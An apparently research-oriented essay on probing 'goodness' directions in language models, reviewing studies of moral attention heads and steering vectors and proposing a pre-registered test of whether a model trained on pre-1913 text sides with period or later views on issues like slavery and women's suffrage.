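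Liga and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts are specifically moral. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, which make one phrase better than the other. Five people rated 242 of these pairs without knowing each pair's intended category, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

| Kind of pair | Number kept | Example |
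|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after good or bad weather |

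The researchers gave these phrases to 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or just "is". They scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference in score between the better and worse versions measured how strongly the model favored the better one.

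They then looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that bring in information from earlier words. They ran the worse version of a pair but copied in the output of one head from the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. Repeating this for every head gave each head a share of the total effect on that pair:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

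Ten attention heads in each model had already stood out on a separate set of 73 moral pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share averaged 1.00 (97.5 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs than for the others.

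The models also relied on these heads. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23 per cent of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other judgments of conduct. On 400 scenarios from other researchers, the same change removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

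The most relevant result for a goodness direction comes from Liga and colleagues, who added one to the models' hidden states. They calculated it as the difference of means between the better and worse versions of the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, without using any moral pairs. In all 14 models, adding it made moral verdicts more favourable, along with the other judgments of conduct and descriptions of things like the weather or a harvest. In a separate comparison, directions from moral pairs alone and from the other judgments of conduct alone had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94, where 1 means parallel.

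They also searched for moral features with sparse autoencoders, programs that describe each hidden state as a sum of a few recurring patterns. The patterns that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase did, and moral phrases without the word barely activated them. A researcher who ends every test phrase with "morally" could mistake a response to that word for a response to the act.

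The models contained information about which acts were moral matters. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But this information had little influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11 per cent, though it affected other verdicts less or not at all.

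When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of completing a sentence with a word like "good", the ten attention heads mattered more than every random set in fewer than half of the models. The shared mechanism may therefore be partly about using evaluative words. But a period-trained model learns its morals from the same kind of words, so a direction fitted to its hidden states could well be just as general.

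Cho and colleagues found an even wider overlap, between moral goodness, good grammar and high price. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, one model rated a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. But grammatical errors barely changed how moral the models rated an act, which is mildly reassuring for tests that use old-fashioned phrasing.

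### Separate directions for separate moral concerns

Other researchers have found several moral directions in the same model. They start from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human morality rests on a few distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calculated a direction for each of these five concerns in 14 models. They used about 200 short scenarios per concern and another set about breaches of social convention, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, though the weakest did only slightly better than chance. They also added each direction to the models' hidden states and gave the models a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers moved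 roughly in proportion to the amount added.

Reblitz-Richardson studied three base models and added a sixth concern, liberty. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones matched in length and topic. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained on properties such as tense, topic and sentiment.

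These findings agree with Liga and colleagues' that models can tell different kinds of moral matter apart. Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for theories in which morality has several independent parts, and as evidence against reducing it to harm. But a model could distinguish these subjects and still judge them all in the same way, just as a court can sort its cases into theft and assault and use the same procedure to decide both. Liga and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model's verdicts on different subjects do come from shared components.

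The size of the effects is harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues' directions reliably changed answers, whereas removing the specifically moral information in Liga and colleagues' models changed verdicts by only a few per cent. The studies' different measures may explain the gap. Adding a loyalty direction could make a model rate loyalty as more important on a questionnaire without changing its verdict on a particular betrayal. Applying both measures to the same directions would help show whether they do.

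Reblitz-Richardson's shared component could reflect emotional charge rather than a specifically moral direction. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having run the control that would separate the two. These probes also distinguish moral text from neutral text, not good acts from bad ones, so they could show that a model represents slavery as a moral subject but not whether it represents slavery as wrong.

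Reblitz-Richardson's probes were right 51 per cent of the time on an untrained model, which is about chance, and 97 per cent of the time after 5,000 training steps, still early in training. Moral distinctions may therefore appear in models trained on much less text than today's largest models. Yu and colleagues found that post-training weakened all five directions in one model and strengthened the care direction in another, which is another reason to probe base models.

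When Reblitz-Richardson moved from plain statements to short stories, the directions still ranked the moral sentence above its neutral partner more than 90 per cent of the time, but the dividing points no longer worked. The side of the dividing point on which "holding a man as a slave" falls could therefore depend on how closely its style matches the examples, so its rank among similar phrases would be more dependable. Directions calculated from an independent set of moral scenarios also had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with Reblitz-Richardson's, so a test needs more than one set of examples.

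### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can be accurate even if the property it reads plays little part in how the model organises its hidden states. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) attributes this to the many different ways a network combines its input, even when its settings are random. With enough of these combinations, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smoothly varying property. In the paper's simulation, about 100 numbers per input from untrained networks were enough for a probe to recover two underlying coordinates almost perfectly.

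Kutluozen and colleagues therefore suggest also running the prediction backwards, from the property to the hidden states:

reverse score = 1 − (variation the property leaves unexplained ÷ total variation)

In one of the vision models tested, probes explained 88 per cent of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, but those positions explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. In an untrained copy, the positions explained 2 per cent of the variation in activations. Training had clearly made position more prominent, though most of what the model represented was something else.

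Kutluozen and colleagues have not yet tried the reverse score on language models. A low score for morality would be unsurprising, because a hidden state also has to reflect grammar, topic and style. It would still be a concern, because they expect directions with low scores to become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input, and the period test depends on a direction staying reliable when it is moved from stable items to reversed ones.

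Reblitz-Richardson's result on the untrained model rules out random combinations as the whole explanation for moral probes' results, but it does not show that a model uses the information a probe detects. In Liga and colleagues' work, for example, a simple classifier could identify which of the five standards a phrase involved from the output of the ten selected heads, with 83 per cent accuracy. It did equally well with ten random heads, even though removing random heads had almost no effect on the verdicts.

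Cho and colleagues tested whether one model used its moral direction by reversing it, which lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Removing the direction had not worked reliably, perhaps because the model held the same information elsewhere. Reversing it also improved the model's price estimates, raising their correlation with real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So the model used the direction, but not only for moral questions.

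A probe's accuracy also depends on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent accuracy. A period-trained model might similarly have no clear direction for "good" but a very clear one for "what the writer of this passage approves of".

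Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a moral direction holds only for a given model, layer, definition and set of examples. Liga and colleagues report a mechanism shared by 14 models, but all 14 were trained on modern text. It is unknown whether a model trained only on text from before 1875 would have the same mechanism.

### How a general direction could condemn slavery

Without "morally" in the prompt, Liga and colleagues' ten attention heads mattered as much for judgments of winning or losing a raffle as for judgments of conduct. This fits the valence reading, in which the heads track whether something is good or bad in general. If a period-trained model evaluates things in the same way, it could score "holding a man as a slave" as bad because of the misfortune the phrase describes, even if every writer in the training text had approved of slaveholding.

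Models may still take account of who suffers. Liga and colleagues also compared phrases about harm to others with phrases about harm to oneself, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt and without fastening one's own. The models judged the harm to others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never judged it less strongly. A model can therefore distinguish wronging someone from bad luck to some extent, but a single direction may not preserve that distinction.

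A general direction could produce the opposite error for women's suffrage. Many nineteenth-century writers called it improper for a woman to vote, and the models used the same heads for etiquette as for morals. "A woman casting a vote" might therefore be scored as bad because it was a breach of manners, even if the writers did not consider it a moral wrong. The direction would then appear to match later opinion on slavery and period opinion on suffrage, without tracking moral opinion in either case.

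Researchers have begun to select directions with this problem in mind. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), a study of how accounts of earlier deeds affect a model's later choices, considers many candidate directions and favours those that respond less when a morally good deed is replaced with something pleasant but morally irrelevant.

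## How to run the test on a period-trained model

Nobody appears to have run the whole test yet, so this procedure is a proposal. Most of its parts come from work on other questions. Liga and colleagues worked out how to compare moral phrases with other kinds of phrase in modern models, and *Time Machine Experiments* lists what a researcher has to check before drawing conclusions from a period-trained model.

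### Deciding everything in advance

A researcher who has seen the scores can usually find a plausible reason to drop an inconvenient item or switch layers. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that choices about prompts, answers and items can "manufacture the contrast" that a study reports. The remedy is to write down the model, items, layers, pass mark and meaning of each possible result before running the test.

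Liga and colleagues did this with their pairs of phrases. They also ran each model on every candidate pair, including those the raters later rejected, and did not look at the results until the list of accepted pairs was final. The raters never saw a model's output, so the results could not influence which pairs were accepted. In a period test, historians could do the rating.

The researcher should choose the cutoff first, because it determines which items are reversed. TypewriterLM is probably the most practical choice. Its weights and training text are public, and the text stops in 1913, before Britain or the United States gave women the vote nationally. It can't be used to test the abolition of slavery as a future event, but the steps would be the same for a model with an earlier cutoff. The researcher should use the base version, since Yu and colleagues conclude that moral directions form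 during pretraining and that post-training selectively alters them.

### Writing the items

The test needs several sets of phrases. These examples suit a cutoff of 1913.

| Set | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stable items for fitting | Keeping a promise; robbing a traveller | Find the direction |
| Held-out stable items | Returning a lost purse; poisoning a well | Check the direction |
| Reversed items | A woman voting for a member of Parliament; sterilising a person judged unfit | Compare the period consensus with the later view |
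| Painful but permitted acts | Pulling a rotten tooth; setting a broken leg | Control for valence |
| Pleasant but condemned acts | Feasting on stolen money | Control for valence |
| Factual statements | Iron sinks in water; the continents were once joined | Compare goodness with truth |

The fitting items must be unrelated to the reversed ones. If the good examples included "freeing a prisoner" and the bad ones included "putting a man in chains", they would build an answer about slavery into the direction. Including "obeying one's master" among the good examples could build in the opposite answer. For a test of women's suffrage, the researcher should leave out anything about women, elections or government, and draw the fitting items from subjects such as theft, honesty and gratitude.

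Liga and colleagues' rules for matching phrases would work well for a period test. The two versions of each pair had the same length, no phrase contained a word the researchers counted as a verdict, and no two pairs shared half of their main words. They kept a moral pair only if at least four of five raters agreed which version was better and that the difference was moral. For a period test, at least four of five historians could confirm that readers in 1913 would have understood the phrase as readers do now, and that most print of the time expressed the stated view.

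Period vocabulary matters too, and one phrasing of each item is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* wrote two to five candidate sentences for each subject and tried them on the model before choosing. A probe study could keep three wordings of each item and average their scores, so the item still counts once.

### Fitting and checking the direction

The researcher runs the model on every fitting item and records the hidden state at the last word in every layer. The difference of means gives a direction and a dividing point for each layer. The researcher then tests whether each direction works on the held-out stable items, which were not used to find it.

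TypewriterLM has 32 layers, and the best of 32 results will look good partly by luck. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, corrects for this with a permutation test. In the period test, the researcher would shuffle the "good" and "bad" labels at random, search all 32 layers for the best result, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The best result with the real labels should beat nearly all of the results with shuffled labels.

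The researcher should choose the main layer using stable items only, then report the reversed items at every layer so readers can see whether the choice mattered. The middle of the model is a sensible place to start. In Liga and colleagues' models, the preference for the better phrase formed about halfway through the layers, or about two thirds of the way through when the prompt contained the word "morally". In a model with 32 layers, those points would be around layer 17 and layer 21, respectively.

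Other fitting methods should give much the same result as the difference of means. One is a linear classifier trained on the same labels. Another takes the main axis of the differences between matched good and bad phrases, and needs labels only to decide which end is good. If slavery or women's votes fall on the good side under one method and the bad side under another, the researcher has no single result to report.

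The pass mark should be high, perhaps 34 correct out of 40 held-out items. A score of 27 would be evidence of some moral signal, since random guessing would score that high only about 2 per cent of the time. But if a direction misplaced 13 ordinary acts, we could learn little from where it placed a controversial one.

The dividing point is probably the most fragile part of the method, because it depends on the averages of the fitting items and may be wrong for other phrases. The researcher should also report each reversed item's rank among the stable ones. A phrase that scores above 38 of the 40 held-out items is on the good side wherever the dividing point is.

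### The later-view share

The main result is the later-view share, the fraction of reversed items that the direction places on the later view's side:

later-view share = reversed items placed on the later view's side ÷ all reversed items

Suppose the direction places both "a woman voting for a member of Parliament" and "sterilising a person judged unfit" on the good side. The verdict on voting matches the later view and the verdict on sterilisation matches the period consensus, so the later-view share for the two phrases is one half.

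About half of the reversed items should be acts that later opinion came to accept, and half acts it came to condemn. Otherwise a badly placed dividing point could produce the whole result. For example, a direction that classified every unfamiliar phrase as bad would have a later-view share of 100 per cent on a list made up only of acts later condemned, but 50 per cent on a balanced list.

Ordinary errors also affect the later-view share. A direction that misplaces 10 per cent of stable items would probably misplace a similar fraction of reversed ones, so we should expect a later-view share of about 10 per cent even if the direction follows the period consensus.

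### Changing the direction to see whether verdicts move

To find out whether the model uses the direction to produce verdicts, a researcher can change a phrase's position along it while the model is running and watch what happens to the words the model predicts next. Let u be the direction scaled to length 1. Adding an amount a of it to a hidden state h gives

h′ = h + a u

To neutralise the direction, the researcher moves the hidden state to the dividing point:

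h′ = h + (m − h · u) u

Here m is the dividing point measured along u. In the two-number example from the first section, the direction was (4, 3), so u is (0.8, 0.6), and the dividing score of 11.5 gives m = 2.3. The slavery phrase at (3, 1) lies 3 units along u. Neutralising the direction moves the phrase back 0.7 units to (2.44, 0.58), which scores 11.5.

Researchers often remove a direction by setting the position along it to zero instead. In this example, that would move the phrase to (0.6, −0.8) and give it a score of 0, which is far on the bad side. A harsher verdict would then come from the arithmetic, not from anything the model had learned about slavery.

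The researcher can get a verdict by giving the model an unfinished sentence, such as "A woman voting for a member of Parliament is", and comparing the probabilities of favourable and unfavourable next words, as Liga and colleagues did. The model often continues a bare sentence like this with something other than a judgment. In one small model, Liga and colleagues found that evaluative words received only 2 to 16 per cent of the probability without "morally" in the prompt. Putting two example sentences in front, one about a sunny day at the beach and one about a flat tyre, raised this to 31 to 63 per cent. For a 1913 model, the examples could be about a fine harvest and a lame horse.

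If the model relies on the direction, neutralising it should shrink the difference between the model's verdicts on good and bad stable items more than neutralising random directions does. It should also weaken the model's verdicts on reversed items. Adding the direction is less informative. When Liga and colleagues added theirs three quarters of the way through the layers, the verdicts on both versions of a pair became more favourable, by 40 to 240 per cent of the original difference between them.

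This step also needs repeating across layers. *Echoes of Deeds* reports that in seven of eight models, the layer chosen as best for changing the model's behaviour was not the layer where moral information was easiest to read. A direction that is easy to read in layer 17 but changes nothing there might still influence verdicts when applied at another layer.

### Controls for pain and for reported opinion

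Pulling a rotten tooth hurts, but hardly anyone has thought it wrong. If the direction mainly tracks valence, painful but permitted acts like this should fall on the bad side, and feasting on stolen money should fall on the good side. If it tracks approval or goodness, the sides should be reversed. A direction that fails on these items can't support any conclusion about slavery, even if it passed on the stable ones.

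Liga and colleagues also wrote 73 pairs of phrases that differ only in a word that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, such as "with" or "without". A period pair might be "riding off on a horse with its owner's leave" and "riding off on a horse without its owner's leave". Associations with the shared wording can't explain a difference in score, because that wording is the same in both phrases.

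Pleasantness and moral standing can be separated in old text. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) estimated both for 20,788 concepts in American writing from the 1850s onwards. The correlation between them was 0.445, so each accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in the other. They also compared words for diseases with other words that were about equally unpleasant, and the disease words still had worse moral associations. A researcher could similarly compare each reversed item with stable items that are about as painful.

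The direction might instead respond to statements about what people think. To check, the researcher puts each act into two sentences:

- "Most people hold that it is right to rob a traveller."
- "Hardly anyone holds that it is right to rob a traveller."

Both sentences contain the same act and the word "right", but they report opposite opinions. If the direction tracks reported approval, the first should score much higher. If the difference is large enough to move robbery onto the good side, the direction mostly measures what the text says people believe. If the two sentences score about the same, the direction does not just track explicit reports of opinion, though it could still reflect approval that writers expressed less directly.

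### Measuring dissent and leakage

A period-trained model could agree with the later view because some writers in its training text already held it. To measure this, the researcher searches the training text for passages on each reversed item, using euphemisms as well as the obvious words. At least two readers who haven't seen the model's scores then judge which view each writer took. When a passage quotes someone else, they record the view of the writer who included the quotation.

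dissent share = passages taking the later view ÷ passages taking either view

A random sample of 200 passages would be enough for a rough estimate of the dissent share. If 40 of them took the later view, the share would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 15 to 26. If more than half took the later view, the item would not be reversed for this training text and the researcher should drop it. The plan should also state in advance how much dissent counts as common.

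The training text needs to be public for this, which is another reason to choose TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues included 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates in its training text. Speakers in a debate usually make their side clear, so the debates would be a good place to practise the classification.

Later text that leaked into the training data could produce the same agreement, and the usual checks on historical events are not enough to rule this out. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can't identify leakage, because models also know more about the years just before the cutoff than about later ones. Four leading models failed this check on questions whose answers they could not have memorised. A model with a 1913 cutoff has a similar advantage on women's suffrage, since it has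 legitimately learned from years of campaigning.

*Lüshi-1840* offers a cleaner way to find where a model's knowledge stops. Its developer used long annals compiled after the cutoff, with each entry tied to the year it describes. The style should stay fairly constant from year to year, so a change in how well the model predicts the entries is more likely to reflect its knowledge of those years.

The most useful check for the moral test would be to plant leakage, as Zhang and Stadie did with twin models. A researcher could train two small models on the same period text, adding a few hundred later passages in favour of women's votes to the training data of one. If the two models scored almost the same on the women's votes item, a few misdated volumes would be unlikely to explain a large effect in the main model, although a larger model might learn more from each passage.

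The researcher should also search the main model's training text for passages on each item written after the model's cutoff, but the search may miss some. TypewriterLM generated a statement that a conference in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919, six years after the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source.

### Comparison models

Faulty items or a faulty method could make a period-trained model appear to reflect the views of its period. To help rule this out, the researcher fits a direction in Talkie's web-trained twin with the same stable items and scores the same reversed items. Modern text mostly expresses the later view, so the twin should have a high later-view share. If it doesn't, the items or the method probably need fixing before anyone interprets Talkie's result.

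This comparison works only for changes after Talkie's 1930 cutoff, such as those on eugenics and Prohibition. The two models also differ in more than date, because web pages cover different subjects from old books and contain fewer scanning errors. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that no available model differs from a period-trained one in its cutoff alone. The twin can show that the test can detect the later view, but not that every difference between the models comes from moral change.

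Models with successive cutoffs allow a closer comparison. Ranke-4B would be the most capable such family if its developers release it. StoriesLM, a family of much smaller models that Sarkar built from American newspapers, covers more dates. Luo and colleagues describe its members as having 110 million parameters and cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports that each version continues the training of the previous one on the following year's news. Neighbouring versions therefore differ by only one year of text.

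The phrase "a woman casting a vote" stays the same across a family of models with different training cutoffs, while the balance of opinion in the training text changes. If the phrase's score rises as the share of dissent in the text rises, the direction is probably tracking the opinions in the text. If the phrase was already on the good side when few writers supported women's votes, dissent is a less likely explanation. Fixed features of the phrase, such as its length, can't explain a change in score from one cutoff to the next, but the associations of its words could change along with opinion.

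The choice of reversals also controls for general support for reform. Later opinion accepted abolition and women's suffrage but rejected eugenics and Prohibition, so a direction that matches the later view on all four can't simply represent support for reform. No single training cutoff suits all four, so the researcher would have to combine results from several models.

### The same test on scientific facts

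A researcher can run a parallel test on truth, where people agree much more about the answers. The fitting items are statements that readers accepted or rejected both then and now, such as "iron sinks in water" and "iron floats on water". The reversed items are statements that scientists later changed their minds about. For a 1913 cutoff, one could be "the Sun lies near the centre of the Milky Way", which most astronomers then believed and none believes now. Another could be "the continents were once joined together". Alfred Wegener proposed this in 1912, but most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s.

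Researchers can then measure how often the truth direction matches later science on these statements and compare that share with the later-view share for morals. If both directions match the opinion of 1913, the moral result may only reflect how language models learn from text, not anything specific to morality. If the truth direction often matches later science while the goodness direction matches the views of its period, the difference needs an explanation specific to morality, or at least to how people write about it.

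*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect the truth direction to match what people believed in the model's period. It describes the "truth" that language models represent as consistency with the majority of examples in their training data. On that account, a model whose sources mostly put the Sun near the centre of the galaxy should represent that claim as true. But old text also contains evidence that scientists had not yet put together, such as the matching coastlines of Africa and South America. Similarly, it contains arguments against cruelty that most writers did not apply to slavery.

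Truth directions do not always generalize to new kinds of statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* describes an earlier finding that probes fitted to positive statements fail on negated ones, so the fitting set should include sentences such as "iron does not float on water". *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites research in which truth probes worked on similar tasks but failed on very different ones. A direction fitted only to the locations of cities might therefore fail on geology, so the researcher should check it on settled scientific statements before scoring the reversed ones.

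The dissent and leakage checks apply here too. Wegener's proposal was in print before 1913, though mostly in German. One misdated geology textbook in the training data could also expose a model to the idea that continents move.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a model with a cutoff of 1830, 40 held-out stable items and 40 reversed ones. The dissent share is above the planned threshold for half of the reversed items and below it for the rest.

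| Items | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out stable items | 36 of 40 correct | 90% | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| All reversed items | 26 of 40 on the later view's side | 65% | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Reversed items with common dissent | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Reversed items with rare dissent | 9 of 20 | 45% | 0.26 to 0.66 |

The intervals use the Wilson formula, which behaves better than the simplest alternative when counts are small. For a share p of n items, the two ends are

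(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.65 and n = 40, this gives 0.495 and 0.779.

The direction passed the test on the stable items. Its later-view share of 65 per cent is far above the roughly 10 per cent expected from a direction that followed the period consensus with the same error rate. This total alone might suggest that the model partly anticipated later morality, though the interval just includes 50 per cent, the share expected by chance.

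The split by dissent suggests a simpler explanation, that the model learned the later view from writers who already held it. The direction matched that view on 17 of the 20 items where many writers held it, but on only 9 of the 20 where few did. Coin tosses would match at least 9 about three-quarters of the time. If the model had reached the later view independently, the direction should also have matched it on well over half of the items with rare dissent, where the text offered little support for it. Randomly shuffling the 40 results between the two groups would produce a gap at least this large, in favour of the items with common dissent, only about 1 per cent of the time.

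The approval reading does not fit perfectly either. With a 10 per cent error rate, it predicts that about 2 of the 20 items with rare dissent would fall on the later view's side, but 9 did. The readers may have missed some of the dissent, or the direction may have partly tracked pain or may work badly on unfamiliar subjects.

A model may do better on items with common dissent because it copied the dissent or because it has some moral insight. People may have protested earliest against the plainest wrongs, and a model with some insight would also do best on those. Splitting the items by how common dissent was can't separate the two explanations. Comparing models with successive training cutoffs could, because the act stays the same while the amount of dissent changes. The researcher should also check that the items with common dissent aren't simply the more painful ones.

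Twenty items are too few to rule out a small amount of insight. *Reading or Remembering?*, which tests whether economic forecasts benefit from a model's knowledge of later events, reports the smallest effect its test could detect, and a report on a moral test should do the same. The direction would have to place at least 15 of the 20 items with rare dissent on the later view's side for the interval to exclude one half. It would reach 15 about four times in five if its true rate were 80 per cent, but only about one time in eight if the rate were 60 per cent.

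All of these calculations treat the items as independent, which they may not be. "Holding a man as a slave", "selling a slave at auction" and "returning a runaway to his master" are all about slavery. If the model associates slavery with suffering, or if its training text includes a large abolitionist collection, all three will probably move together, and counting them as three separate successes would overstate the evidence.

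Suppose 12 of the 20 items with common dissent were about slavery, and the direction placed all 12 on the bad side. Counting those 12 as one item leaves 9 items, 6 of them on the later view's side, compared with 9 of 20 where dissent was rare. Random shuffling would now produce a gap at least this large, with the same sign, about a quarter of the time, so most of the evidence for an effect of dissent is gone.

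*Time Machine Experiments* dealt with a similar problem by averaging each participant's answers before running its tests, so that a person who answered four questions counted once. A researcher can average the items on each topic in the same way and then compare topics. The number of topics then matters more than the number of phrases. Shuffling would produce a perfect separation in the expected direction one time in 20 with three topics in each dissent group, and one time in 70 with four. A convincing test therefore needs about eight unrelated reversals that all suit the same cutoff. For 1913, a researcher could add contraception, interracial marriage and sex before marriage to women's votes and compulsory sterilisation, but would still need to find at least three more.

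## What it would show if the direction sides with the period

Suppose a researcher runs the test on a 1913 model with enough unrelated topics, and the later-view share is 10 per cent, about the rate at which the direction misplaces stable items. The direction places a woman voting on the bad side and compulsory sterilisation on the good side. The most obvious explanation is that the direction tracks what the writers approved of, but three others also fit the result, and each needs a different follow-up.

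| Explanation | What further work should find |
|---|---|
| The direction tracks approval in the text | Its verdicts follow praise and blame, even for an invented custom |
| It tracks goodness, but the model learned false facts | Correcting the facts moves the reversed items |
| It tracks goodness, but the model is too small to apply its principles | Larger models trained on the same text match the later view more often |
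| The probe found the wrong direction | Another direction that passes the same checks gives different verdicts |

### Approval in the text

Approval is the most likely explanation at the outset, because developers train a model to predict what people wrote. Kocur treats the Polish models' antisemitic output as evidence that they learned the period's text "without sanitising it".

It is hard to confirm from real text that a model's goodness direction depends on what its training text approves of, because texts that differ in approval usually differ in other ways too. Southern newspapers of the 1850s praised slavery more than Northern ones did, but they also made different factual claims about how slaves lived. If models trained on the two presses had different goodness directions, either the praise or the factual claims could be the reason.

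A researcher could avoid this problem by inventing a custom with a nonsense name, writing a few hundred passages about it in period style, and adding them to the training text of four small models. For two of the models, the passages would describe the custom as painful for those who undergo it, and for the other two as harmless. Within each pair, the writers would praise the custom in one model's text and condemn it in the other's. If the painful custom scores well when writers praise it, the direction tracks approval. If it scores badly whether writers praise or condemn it, the direction responds to the harm, which would point to valence or goodness.

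### False beliefs about people

Moral conclusions usually depend on facts as well as principles. Someone in 1913 might have held that everyone able to judge public questions should have a say in them, and still have opposed votes for women because they believed women lacked that ability. Wilson's *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?* describes similar beliefs behind ancient slavery. Aristotle thought that nature suited some people to manual labour, and the privileged feared that art and science would end without slaves to support a leisured class.

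Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, argues that agreement on all the nonmoral facts would end almost all disagreement about everyday moral issues. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, doubt this. They point to a dispute over welfare spending between the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who both seemed to have thought the matter through and still disagreed widely. The women who signed the 1889 appeal against suffrage are another difficult case for Boyd's claim. Their argument about war and heavy industry rested on facts that were broadly true at the time, so correcting any false beliefs they held would have left much of it intact.

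To test this explanation, a researcher can state the corrected fact just before the item: "Women judge public questions as soundly as men do. A woman voting for a member of Parliament". But anyone who wrote that first sentence in 1913 was probably a suffragist, so the score could change even if the direction tracks only approval, because suffragists approved of women voting. The researcher therefore needs a comparison sentence that suggests the same kind of writer without stating the fact, such as "The Women's Suffrage Society met on Tuesday".

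fact effect = score after the corrected fact − score after the comparison sentence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the item scores 6 on its own, 13 after the corrected fact and 12 after the comparison sentence about a meeting on Tuesday, and that the dividing point is 11.5. Both sentences move the item to the good side, and the fact effect is only 1, the difference between 13 and 12. Stable items should follow the same sentences, in case any opening sentence raises every score.

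The stated facts must not include the moral conclusion. For example, "Women are men's equals" could mean that women deserve the same rights as men, which is the question being tested. The prompts should also be short, because *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie as less able than leading modern models to stay coherent over a long conversation.

A model's factual errors may also differ from those in its sources. When Kocur gave the largest Polish model the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", it wrote in the style of a population study and made up the figures. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, the number of Jews in the whole province at 82,000. A researcher should therefore check what the model predicts about women's abilities before deciding which facts to correct.

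### A model too small to apply its principles

Participants who talked to Talkie noticed that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard. A model might do this because it is too small to connect the principle to the case, but modern models do it too. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that called such gaps between principles and concrete judgments "moral hypocrisy". A model could also have learned the inconsistency from its sources, since people did the same, including the abolitionists whose societies refused Black members.

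Sometimes the missing step looks short. *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, an online post about AI alignment, suggests that it would be easy to train Talkie to favour gay rights, because they follow from personal autonomy, a principle older than 1930. A commenter then asked Talkie about homosexuality. Neutral questions produced answers that gay people belonged in asylums rather than jails. Favourable questions produced answers that described homosexuality as a harmless vice but still supported keeping gay people out of the armed forces. The commenter suspected that Talkie's small size made it easy to persuade, and the post's author replied that going along with a positive framing is weak evidence of a model's values.

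To find out whether size matters, researchers need models of different sizes trained on the same text. The period-trained models that Luo and colleagues compared differ in cutoff as well as size, so Kocur's Polish models are better suited to this test. Given the Galicia heading, the 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the 349-million-parameter model produced the false statistics. The larger model's output was more sophisticated but no less prejudiced. However, this compares only one output from each model, and both models are far smaller than Talkie.

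An easier check is to test whether the model can apply a principle to an uncontroversial case. For example, the researcher could state that a borrower should return what he borrows, and then score "keeping a neighbour's telescope after promising to return it". If the model applies principles correctly to dozens of unfamiliar cases like this but not to women's votes, its size is unlikely to explain the failure.

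### The wrong direction

Keeping a promise differs from robbing a traveller in many ways, so a direction can sort the stable items well without being about morality. Liga and colleagues also used pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. Raters gave these pairs an average of 0.2 for how moral they were, on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral pairs. Yet the direction calculated from them changed moral verdicts in every model. A woman's vote could therefore score badly only because it was considered bad manners.

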